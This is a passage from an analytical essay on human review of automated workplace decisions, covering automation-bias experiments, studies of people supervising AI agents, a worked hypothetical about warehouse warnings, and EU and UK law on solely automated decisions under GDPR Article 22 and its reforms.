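EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and "may even perpetuate it". The first claim follows from the results, but the second is less clear because nobody tested the software deciding alone. The software strongly favoured men and people often ignored it, so its decisions alone would probably have been more discriminatory. People seem to have reduced the effect of its bias without recognising it.

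In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and put the company's interests before their own view of what was fair. For dismissals, this may matter more than how attentive reviewers are. A manager can notice that a warning is unfair, have the authority to cancel it, and still approve it because she thinks the company wants her to.

Both experiments leave open what counts as a mistake. A mammogram has a correct rating, but people disagree about what a fair shortlist looks like. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that such disagreement makes automation bias hard to prove, because nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been, and that expert testimony may be the only workable evidence for now. Reviewing warnings at the depot involves both questions of fact, such as whether the scanner failed, and judgements, such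 as whether helping a colleague excuses 20 slow minutes.

### People supervising AI agents

The newest research concerns AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. Sometimes the code was correct, sometimes it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes it had a silent defect that passed the checks. The researchers recorded where people looked, what they clicked and their heart activity.

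Participants readily spotted faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and some found evidence of the defect but misread it. They would have looked diligent in a log of their activity. An employer who measures oversight by the minutes a manager spends in each file, or by how many tabs she opens, could also mistake activity for effective review.

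In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and lists its steps for the user. Twelve employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with agents, supervised it on three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or crashed, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Supervision therefore did not guarantee a correct result, but these figures count finished tasks, so they do not give the share of the agent's errors that people caught.

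The team then designed a better display that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. This suggests that a clearer display may not be enough to fix oversight, although 12 people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

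A person can also miss errors because there are many other checkers. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a human ran with a team of AI agents. The human detected 12% of the errors made by one group of agents in the first two experiments, and 26% in the third. These low figures do not necessarily indicate carelessness, since agents caught many of the errors themselves. Agents tended to diagnose problems from code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense.

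That division of labour could also work at the depot. Software is better at detecting that a scanner sent no signal for 12 minutes, while a manager is more likely to know that the lift was broken all morning.

Human help also has to come early enough. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, where human staff could take over conversations from an AI agent. Their intervention worked better when the agent had hit a technical problem or when staff chose to step in. It helped much less when the software brought them in only after the customer was upset. Likewise, a worker who gets a sympathetic hearing after an undeserved warning may be harder to satisfy than one whose manager asked questions before any warning went out.

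All this evidence shares a weakness with most empirical research on oversight, which relies on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Neither hiring experiment involved warnings or dismissals, and no participant had to work the next day beside the person they had judged. Knowing the worker could make managers more careful or lead them to play favourites.

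Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of over a hundred experiments on people working with AI. Wilson and colleagues report in their paper on humanwashing that, on average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, and that the losses were in decision tasks. This is a demanding standard, since a manager with software can do better than a manager without it and still do worse than the software alone. The combination did better than either alone when the human was the stronger partner to begin with, and worse when the AI was. This favours human review of disciplinary decisions as long as managers know things about the work that the software does not. It also implies that the case for review could weaken as the software improves, at least if only accuracy matters.

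### The depot's 33 hours

An employer has to decide how to use a reviewer's limited time. In the hypothetical depot, 100 of the 1,000 flags each month are wrong. If a manager must approve each flag before a warning goes out, and she spends two minutes on each, the work takes about 33 hours a month. If she catches 30% of the errors at that speed, she stops 30 undeserved warnings and the other 70 go out.

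She could spend the same 33 hours examining 100 flags for 20 minutes each, which is enough time to read the scanner log and talk to the worker. Suppose the depot selects flags that look doubtful, such as those that coincide with a scanner fault or come from workers with clean records. If these 100 flags contain half of all the errors and she catches 60% of those 50, she again stops 30 undeserved warnings and 70 remain. If the depot picks the 100 flags at random instead, they contain about ten errors. At the same rate, she catches about six and about 94 remain.

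| Review plan (hypothetical) | Flags examined | Minutes each | Errors among them | Share caught | Undeserved warnings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every flag | 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| Examine doubtful flags | 100 | 20 | 50 | 60% | 70 |
| Examine a random sample | 100 | 20 | 10 | 60% | 94 |

The catch rates are invented, and the result depends on them. If two-minute approval catches only 12% of errors, 88 undeserved warnings remain and the targeted plan is clearly better. But the targeted plan also assumes that half of the selected flags are wrong, which is five times the rate among all flags. An employer who can identify doubtful flags that well could probably stop the software from raising many of them.

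The sum also leaves out correct flags that the manager wrongly cancels. If she is hurried and cancels one in twenty of the 900 correct flags, 45 workers escape a warning required by the rules. Under the targeted plan she sees only 50 correct flags, so at the same error rate she would cancel two or three. Many people would mind a missed warning less than an undeserved one, but it is unfair to colleagues who were warned for the same conduct, and an employer will certainly count it as a mistake.

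The table also doesn't show who bears the remaining errors. Under the targeted plan, 900 workers receive a warning that nobody has reviewed, so the 50 wrongly flagged workers among them have no chance of a correction. The EDPS makes a similar objection to sampling, especially where a system works less well for some groups than for others. If the software is worst at judging workers with a disability, and the depot's selection rule does not select them for review, the plan could leave them worse off than hasty approval would. The EDPS suggests more review for high-risk and low-confidence cases, samples that represent different groups, and openness about how the organisation draws the samples.

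Random checks help estimate the software's error rate, so a depot might still spend a few of its hours on them and the rest on doubtful flags.

### Does review make bad software respectable?

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, would question whether the depot should be using this software at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that such policies rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, a rule requiring oversight fails to help and also makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green calls oversight policies "a loophole" through which agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm.

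Suppose the depot's director learns that one flag in ten is wrong. If no one reviewed the flags, he would have to fix the software or defend a process that issues 100 undeserved warnings a month. But because a manager reviews them, he can say that every case is checked, and the pressure to fix the software is gone. If she catches 30% of the wrong flags, 70 workers a month still get an undeserved warning.

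The second part of the argument is that the human reviewer can take the blame for the system's mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system, in her words, "at the expense of the nearest human operator". When a packer challenges his dismissal, the employer can point to the manager's name on the form and say that she approved it, even though she had only two minutes, a score and a target.

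Expecting blame for bad approvals should make reviewers more careful about approving, but they can still fear overriding the system because the two risks arise at different times. An override attracts attention the same day, while a wrong approval does so only if the worker complains and someone investigates. Approving therefore feels safe most of the time, though the approver can be blamed in the rare case that becomes a scandal.

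Green wrote about governments, so his argument needs some adjustment for employers. A public agency usually has to justify its methods, but a private employer may not, so removing the duty to have a human reviewer might leave workers with only the software. Green did not propose that; he wanted agencies to show evidence that an algorithm is appropriate and that people can oversee it, and to get public approval before adopting it.

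The EDPS accepts much of this. It describes human oversight as one safeguard among several, warns that relying on reviewers can legitimise defective systems, and calls for institutional review before an organisation starts using a system. It would reject some systems outright, such as software that claims to read job applicants' emotions. When a failure occurs, it wants investigators to examine the alerts, procedures and workload before blaming the operator. But it does not share Green's pessimism about reviewers, and most of its recommendations are about giving them better conditions.

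### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Giving reviewers more authority and time is the most obvious remedy, but it has the weakest direct evidence. The EDPS says that reviewers must be able to override a system without fearing consequences at work, and need enough time for the kind of judgement involved. The Polish employment offices and Robodebt show what happens without these conditions, but not how many more errors people would catch with them. Neither hiring experiment varied time or authority. A proper test would give some managers two minutes per case and others 20, or protect only some from criticism for overrides, and then count the errors in each group.

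Studies of whether training reduces automation bias have had mixed results. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that training or instructions could not prevent it, which is evidence against relying on the usual slide warning staff not to trust the computer too much. The EDPS cites process-control research in which trainees experienced the system's failures themselves, and reports that this can reduce the bias. For the depot, that would mean having new managers work through past flags that turned out to be wrong and see which ones they would have approved.

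There is less evidence for training against prejudice. Some participants in the University of Washington experiment took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, before looking at résumés. Wilson, Sim and colleagues report that this raised the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Such training might work, but employers should not rely on it yet.

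Explanations can help or hinder reviewers. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with advice from software. They chose less accurately when the advice was wrong and came with a simple explanation. The EDPS also cites research that found explanations reduce blind reliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from getting it right. An explanation that lets a manager check a fact, such as when the scanner lost its signal, seems more promising than one that only makes the score sound reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that people who accepted an agent's wrong answer often justified their decision by citing its "reasonable" process.

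Having the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the software's recommendation addresses anchoring directly. The EDPS describes this practice in radiology. It is harder to arrange in disciplinary cases, since the flag is the only reason the manager is looking at this packer, but the depot could still hide the score and the proposed penalty until the manager has heard the packer's explanation. According to RSNA, the radiologists' society, Dratsch suggested two other measures after the mammography experiment: showing how probable each output is, and making users feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test either measure. Accountability also needs care, given Elish's point, because it helps only if the reviewer has the means to do better.

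The EDPS also suggests adding a second reviewer, who can either check the first reviewer's decisions or review the same cases without seeing them. Independent review should be more reliable, because the second person is not anchored on the first person's answer. But both may still be anchored on the same score, and Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. Doubling the depot's 33 hours to 66 would not necessarily double the number of errors caught.

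For monitors, the main problem is staying alert. Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate friction in the software, staff rotation and training in recognising fatigue. They draw these from earlier research on automation, and their paper does not test them on people who oversee agents. The EDPS describes a method already used in X-ray security screening, where software inserts fictional images of threats at unpredictable moments and the screener learns at once whether they caught each one. This gives screeners something to find even when real threats are rare. The EDPS expects it to keep them alert, but gives no figure for how many more real threats they find and no example from employment.

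The depot could copy the method by planting 20 fictional flags a month among the 1,000, modelled on past errors, and making sure that no worker received a warning because of them. Reviewing them would take the manager 40 minutes a month, at two minutes each. If she approved 14 of the 20, her catch rate would be about 30%. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate, but five months of tests would provide 100. She would have to know that the depot used such tests, though not which flags were fictional, and the tests would have to resemble real errors closely enough that she couldn't recognise them by their style.

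Even if planted flags did not make the reviewer more attentive, they would help address Green's objection, because the employer could no longer assume that review works. A director who knows that his reviewer catches 30% of errors also knows that about 70 undeserved warnings go out each month. If a worker later loses his job over one of those warnings, the director will find it harder to blame the manager who had two minutes to check the flag.

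## When EU law treats a decision as solely automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A warning at the depot therefore falls under Article 22 only if it counts as a decision, no human played a meaningful part in it, and its effects are serious enough.

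*Should we ban automated decisions?* (Adams-Prassl, 2025) traces the rule in Article 22 of the GDPR to a French law of 1978, a German law of 1990 and the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995. For a long time the rule had little effect. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) called Article 22 an unenforceable "second-class right" that had become as ineffective as its 1995 predecessor. Courts in Luxembourg and Amsterdam have since given it more force.

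### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

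The German court hearing her case found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. It asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the score itself could be the decision. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is an automated decision if a third party, such as a lender, "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

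The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, would not have been treated as making a decision.

The same reasoning could apply to work. Suppose the depot buys reliability scores from an outside firm, and the manager refuses to renew the contract of nearly every packer who scores below 40. The firm has probably made an automated decision about each of them, even though the manager signs every letter. If she also looks at attendance, consults the shift supervisor, and often keeps packers with low scores, the firm has only supplied information.

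The law is unclear between those two cases because the court did not explain how heavily someone must rely on a score. Adams-Prassl thinks the judgment added to the confusion about Article 22. The judgment's effect on an employer that runs its own scoring software is also uncertain. The employer could argue that no third party is involved and that the worker knows whom to ask for an explanation. But it would be odd if an employer could escape the rule by buying the software instead of the scores. A court would probably ask whether the manager had a real part in the decision.

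### When a human's part is too small to count

The EU's data protection regulators addressed that question in guidelines last revised in February 2018, which Adams-Prassl reproduces. A controller cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies the software's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For the review to be more than a "token gesture", the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

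An employer would still have to guess how much review is enough. The most detailed official answer is *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, released as a draft for consultation in March. The authority published the final version on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Despite its title, the document mainly covers human involvement before a decision takes effect, rather than the review a worker can ask for afterwards. It groups its criteria under people, technology, process and governance.

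Under the first heading, the draft gives an example that closely resembles the situation at the depot. Software flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer because he clocked in later than his colleagues, and the reviewer quickly notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day. A reviewer therefore needs access to facts that the software lacks and the freedom to use them. The authority warns that without that freedom, the decision could still count as solely automated.

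In another example, a monitoring system emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. She immediately sees that the alert is linked to the wrong person. She has the formal power to correct it but cannot, because nobody has shown her how to change anything in the system. The authority also asks whether reviewers feel free to challenge the software, since a strict hierarchy can discourage them even when the rules allow it.

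The criteria for technology follow from the research on anchoring and automation bias. A red risk score can lead a reviewer to suspect guilt before she has read anything, and a screen with only "yes" and "no" buttons can prevent her from choosing a solution she would have found without the software. The authority suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the software did not select to the queue, so that the reviewer cannot assume everyone in it has done something wrong. It also suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the software's output, then comparing their decisions with that output.

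The authority sets no minimum review time, because the right amount depends on the decision. It warns that giving reviewers less time makes their review less meaningful, and that daily targets can make this worse. Allowing two minutes for each of the depot's 1,000 flags would be hard to defend if checking a scanner log takes five minutes.

According to Digital Policy Alert, the final guidance also calls for monitoring with measures such as override rates, meaning how often reviewers depart from the software's output. But an override rate is hard to interpret without the software's error rate. If the depot's manager cancels five flags in a month when 100 are wrong, she has caught at most 5% of the errors. If only five flags in 1,000 were wrong, a perfect reviewer would also cancel five.

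The guidance does not bind courts, and the authority describes the draft as a tool rather than a checklist. In *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced the final version, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledged that the guidance also leaves open what counts as a "decision" or a significant effect. An employer could follow all of it and still lose in court, though a court would have difficulty calling that employer's review a token gesture.

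### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

The best-known test of nominal review at work came from drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, most of them from the UK. They sued in Amsterdam, where both companies had their European businesses. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud, which ended their work on the app. Those drivers wanted to know what they were accused of and how Uber had reached its conclusion.

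Uber replied that its software only raised suspicions, and that specialist staff investigated them before anyone lost an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it on 4 April 2023. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its staff made a real contribution to the decisions, and considered their role little more than symbolic. It therefore treated the closures as solely automated decisions, which Uber had to explain.

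The outcome depended heavily on evidence. Uber could describe a procedure that involved people, but it had to prove what those people did in the drivers' cases. An employer in the same position would need records of who reviewed each case, what they looked at and what they could have changed, not just a signature on each form.

The litigation also showed that Article 22 can apply to much more than dismissal. The Court of Appeal applied it to Uber's automated ride allocation and fare calculation, which affect what a driver earns. In the case against Ola, the automated decisions included deductions from drivers' earnings and a score for how likely a driver was to commit fraud. These rulings are useful to workers whose pay depends on many automated decisions, each of which may involve very little money, such as a single ride or deduction.

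In October 2023, after the drivers had won their case, the District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had still not properly explained its decisions to two of them. By then they had been fighting the case for about three years. A remedy this slow gives little help to a worker who loses an account and has rent due at the end of the month, although the ruling may have made other companies more careful.

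### A ban or a right to object?

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 forbids significant decisions that are solely automated or only lets people object to them. The words "shall have the right" suggest that it only lets people object. In that case, the depot could let its software warn everyone and would have to stop only for workers who complained. If Article 22 forbids such decisions, the depot would need one of the legal exceptions before its software issued any warnings.

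The structure of the article favours reading it as a ban rather than a right to object. One exception is for people who have given explicit consent, and it would have little purpose if people only had a right to object, because staying silent would have the same effect as consenting. Under recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble, solely automated decisions "should be allowed" in certain listed cases, which also implies that they are otherwise not allowed. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) explains that the EDPB has taken this view for years.

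In its SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. That should settle the question under the current text, though Adams-Prassl still listed it as open in 2025.

The difference between a ban and a right to object matters most for workers who never find out that software made the decision. They can't use a right to object, but a ban covers them, at least on paper, because the regulator can act against the employer without a complaint.

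### The three exceptions and what comes with them

An employer can still leave a significant decision to software, but only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

The contract exception covers only automated decisions that are necessary, which is a stricter test than being useful. The regulators' guidelines describe an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for a job. The employer may be unable in practice to find suitable candidates unless software first removes the irrelevant applications, so the automated sift could be necessary. The depot would find it much harder to show that only software can decide whether to dismiss a packer, because a manager could make that decision in an afternoon.

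Explicit consent needs a clear statement, such as a signed document, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *ADM Case Law* (2022). Consent is also valid only if the person is adequately informed, as Italy's highest civil court held in a case about automated reputation ratings. The form the depot's workers signed would fail both requirements because it mentions only monitoring. A better form might meet them, but the employer would also have to show that the workers were free to refuse it.

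A solely automated significant decision can use special category data, such as health data or trade union membership, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. If the depot's software counts sick leave against packers, the depot cannot rely on the contract exception.

An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must also provide safeguards, including at least the right for workers to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Future of Privacy Forum lists further measures that the EDPB recommends, including regular checks of the data for bias and procedures to prevent errors. Italy's regulator found that the delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho had failed to verify the accuracy of their decisions about riders. In November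 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million, partly because the company had not given riders these rights over its automated decisions.

People cannot easily contest a decision without knowing the reason for it. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. In Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result.

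A company cannot satisfy this requirement by handing over a complicated formula that most people would not understand. But it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the depot could tell a packer that the software counted 22 idle minutes and would not have flagged him at 15. He could then point out that his scanner had been offline for ten of them. If a company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

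The Dutch authority has since drafted guidance on such explanations. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the draft distinguishes general explanations of how a process works from specific explanations of one person's result. The packer mainly needs a specific explanation, because knowing that the software "takes account of scanner activity" would not tell him which ten minutes to dispute.

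### What an employer gains from just enough review

In the EU, as in the UK, a worker loses the rights to human intervention and to contest the result once a human is meaningfully involved in the decision, and the employer no longer needs an exception. The right to an explanation becomes doubtful, because the GDPR guarantees it only for decisions covered by Article 22. Workers keep their general rights to see and correct their data and any rights under employment law.

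The law treats human involvement as either meaningful or not, although how thoroughly people review decisions varies by degree. Suppose a court would consider review at the depot meaningful if the manager spent at least five minutes on each case. Every worker facing a significant decision would have the full set of rights if the manager spent four minutes, but none would if the manager spent five, even though the manager would be only slightly more likely to notice a mistake. Spending 20 minutes would give the employer no further legal advantage under Article 22, so it has a reason to stop at five.

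Workers at the depot could lose the right to contest a warning if a manager reviews the software's flags. This example assumes that the warnings are serious enough to fall under Article 22, that one of the exceptions applies, and that 30% of wrongly warned workers object successfully. If software decides alone, 100 workers get an undeserved warning and 30 have it cancelled, so 70 warnings stand. If a manager reviews every flag and catches 30% of the errors, 70 undeserved warnings also stand, but those workers have no right under Article 22 to contest them. With both safeguards, the manager would stop 30 warnings and 21 of the remaining 70 workers would object successfully, leaving 49 undeserved warnings. The law allows employers to offer both safeguards but does not require it.

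One defense of the rule is that it gives employers a reason to involve people. If the duties were the same either way, some would save the manager's salary and leave everything to software. This is a fair reason to let an employer with proper human review decide without needing an exception to the ban. It is a weaker reason to take away workers' chance to contest a mistake, which costs the employer little if the reviewers are good.

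Governments also use human review to avoid the rules on solely automated decisions. In October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority advised that public bodies may use software to select people for checks without a specific law, so long as someone meaningfully reviews each case before it has consequences (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). It also required them to investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. A government answer to the Dutch parliament, published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), cites this advice in connection with selection tools at the tax, benefits and customs authorities. The discrimination checks are important because the software still determines whom officials look at. If it selects one group too often, that group will face more investigations than others even if officials treat each case fairly.

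While the SCHUFA case was pending, Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, published a warning that software can sort people in the background and escape Article 22 because a human makes the final decision. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) studied systems used in migration and asylum and found that legal definitions fit poorly where software assists officials instead of replacing them. She proposes supplementing the label "automated decision" with a classification of such systems that would help identify their effects on fundamental rights.

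The SCHUFA judgment closes part of the gap, because a score can now count as the decision itself if the person who signs off draws strongly on a score someone else produced. The Uber ruling closes another part by making the company prove what its reviewers did. A gap remains where a reviewer reads the file and sometimes disagrees with the software, but still misses most of its mistakes. Her involvement could well count as meaningful, and the workers affected by the mistakes she misses would then have fewer rights than if nobody had reviewed their cases.

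### Is a right to a human decision worth having?

Supporters of Article 22 usually give three reasons for it: people can catch errors that software makes, being judged by a person who can understand one's reasons is a matter of dignity, and an organisation should not be able to avoid responsibility by blaming its computer. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, put the second reason in constitutional terms, arguing that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions aim to preserve human autonomy, among other values.

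Adams-Prassl disagrees. In the abstract of *The Right to a Human Decision*, he concludes that the right "has failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity. He gives part of his reasoning in a 2025 paper, where he argues that lawmakers misunderstood the technical research on humans in the loop, which does not support a general ban, and that human involvement can even make decisions worse. He cites the "MABA-MABA trap" ("men are better at, machines are better at"). The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price use this term for the assumption that a human and a machine together will have the strengths of both, when they may instead combine their weaknesses.

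The experiments on human reviewers mostly support him on accuracy. The other two reasons also look weak when review is poor. A manager who approves a packer's dismissal in two minutes, without speaking to him, shows him hardly more respect than if she had left the decision to the software. She may also take the blame for a system her director chose.

The best reply is that these are mostly failures of nominal review, which Article 22 does not accept as a human decision. The Amsterdam judges asked what Uber's employees had contributed, rather than whether they were part of the process, and ruled against Uber when it could not show their contribution. An employer that cannot organise review that meets this standard must find an exception and offer the safeguards, or stop using the software for that decision.

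The reply is more convincing about responsibility than about accuracy. Even a careful reviewer with enough time will miss some errors, and the software alone may be more accurate on simple factual questions. But the Uber drivers obtained an order for an explanation because their dismissals counted as automated decisions, and they would have had less to rely on without Article 22. A right that makes a company account for its decisions can be worth having even if it doesn't make them much more accurate.

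Dignity is harder to assess, partly because nobody can measure it. A packer accused of laziness may care a great deal about telling someone that he was helping a colleague with a heavy load, even if the warning stands. This conversation may not have to come before the decision. A prompt hearing afterwards might satisfy him if he received a written warning, but if he were dismissed, he would already have lost his job and income, at least for a time.

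Adams-Prassl's alternative is closer to this reply than his conclusion suggests. He would replace the general ban with rules for particular areas, and suggests that the law could completely forbid automating some decisions, such as ending an employment contract. Elsewhere he would involve people at other stages. Those affected would help shape a system before its use and could challenge individual decisions afterwards, and the whole system would be reviewed regularly. He therefore objects far more to a single rule for everything from phone contracts to dismissals than to a human decision where someone's job is at stake.

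He is probably right that one rule cannot suit all these cases, but his alternatives do not require abolishing Article 22 first. Workers could help design the depot's software and regulators could audit it while a manager still decided each dismissal. Repealing the general right before the specific rules exist would leave many workers without either.

### Where the reform stands

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, including much of the GDPR (William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals*, 2025). The proposal would have changed Article 22 from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would have kept the three exceptions but made the contract exception easier to use, by allowing a decision to count as "necessary" for a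 contract even if a human could have made it just as well.

For a worker, the second change matters more than the first. Today a packer dismissed by software can argue that the automation was unnecessary because a manager could have decided. Under the proposal, that argument would no longer be enough, though the employer would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract. Necessity is easy to show for a monthly pay calculation but more debatable for a penalty over 22 idle minutes.

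The proposal now needs the approval of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. The Council's first compromise text dropped the weakening of Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Council's April explanatory note to the second compromise, describes a text that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions but puts the Commission's looser reading of "necessary" into a recital. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles, so an employer could cite this one to defend an automated dismissal.

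The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, still had that reading. It also included a rule that if several automated methods work equally well, the controller should use the least intrusive one. That could stop the depot from filming its packers if scanner data served the same purpose, but it would not require the depot to use a manager instead of software.

*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the governments' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after failing to adopt an earlier version. The May draft had been revised further by then, so its wording on Article 22 may not match the agreed text. News coverage concentrated on other parts of the package. For example, White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* dealt mainly with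 the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies.

Parliament did not yet have its own position in late October, and negotiations between the two institutions can start only once it does. In June, two of its committees published a joint draft report that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments. The current Article 22 applies until both institutions agree on a final text and it takes effect.

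Regulators are preparing to enforce the rules on solely automated decisions in recruitment, which affects many workers. The EDPB has chosen automated recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action, in which national authorities examine the same issue in the same year and compare their findings. Recruitment is a sensible choice because rejected applicants rarely learn what part software played, and so seldom complain. Regulators can ask employers what part any human played in the rejections.

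## What UK law requires since 2026

Since 5 February 2026, UK data protection law has generally allowed employers to leave significant decisions about workers to software, as long as they provide certain safeguards. Article 22 of the UK GDPR had banned such decisions, with three exceptions. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow them, with two restrictions. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* describes this change, together with looser rules on reusing personal data, as Britain's most material divergence from the EU GDPR since Brexit. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the new articles are not retroactive. A packer dismissed by software in January 2026 would therefore still have to rely on Article 22.

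### The four articles

Article 22A defines a decision as based "solely" on automated processing if it involves no meaningful human involvement. The old Article 22 left "solely" undefined, but the ICO had long required human involvement to be more than a rubber stamp, so this part of the reform mostly wrote existing guidance into law.

Article 22A also requires anyone applying this test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The ICO explains that profiling is often complex, which makes it hard for a human reviewer to explain or challenge the result. A depot manager can check a count of 22 idle minutes against the scanner log. If the software instead used fifty data points to predict that a packer would become unproductive, the manager would have little to check, and a court could more easily find that her review added nothing.

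One of the two restrictions in Article 22B covers significant decisions based "entirely or partly" on special category data. Software can make these decisions alone only if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law and also meets a condition of substantial public interest. Because of the word "partly", the restriction could apply even to a well-meant arrangement. If the depot's software allows a packer with diabetes longer breaks, it uses his health data, and a dismissal based on figures adjusted for those breaks may need to meet one of those conditions. The simplest solution is for a manager to decide his case properly.

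The other restriction concerns "recognised legitimate interests", a lawful basis for purposes that Parliament has approved in advance, such as detecting crime. An employer cannot use this basis for a solely automated significant decision, because it does not require the employer to weigh its purpose against the worker's interests. Employers can still use ordinary legitimate interests, which do require that weighing. The depot therefore no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the packers' contracts, or get their consent, before its software issues warnings.

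Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the employer must give the worker information about the decision and enable him to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. According to the ICO, the information must concern the particular decision and not just repeat a general privacy notice. When it delivers the decision, the employer should also explain how to object. At the depot, the warning letter could list the gaps the software counted and name someone to contact. The ICO also wants employers to track the outcomes of objections, since frequent reversals may mean the software is faulty. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026).

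Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, the responsible government minister, make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement and what counts as a similarly significant effect. Parliament must approve the regulations. The minister could use them to specify that clicking through a queue of scores does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

The minister has less freedom over the safeguards, because regulations can add to them or rule out measures that fall short, but cannot amend Article 22C. It would therefore be easier to weaken workers' protection by changing the definition of involvement. If regulations treated a click as meaningful involvement, Article 22C would not apply to any of the depot's 1,000 monthly warnings, even though its text would be unchanged.

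### What the ICO expects of a reviewer

The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. She should also be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and take into account the data and factors behind the decision. A reviewer can have the authority to alter a decision without the ability to influence it, as in the Dutch regulator's example of a manager who could not work the correction screen.

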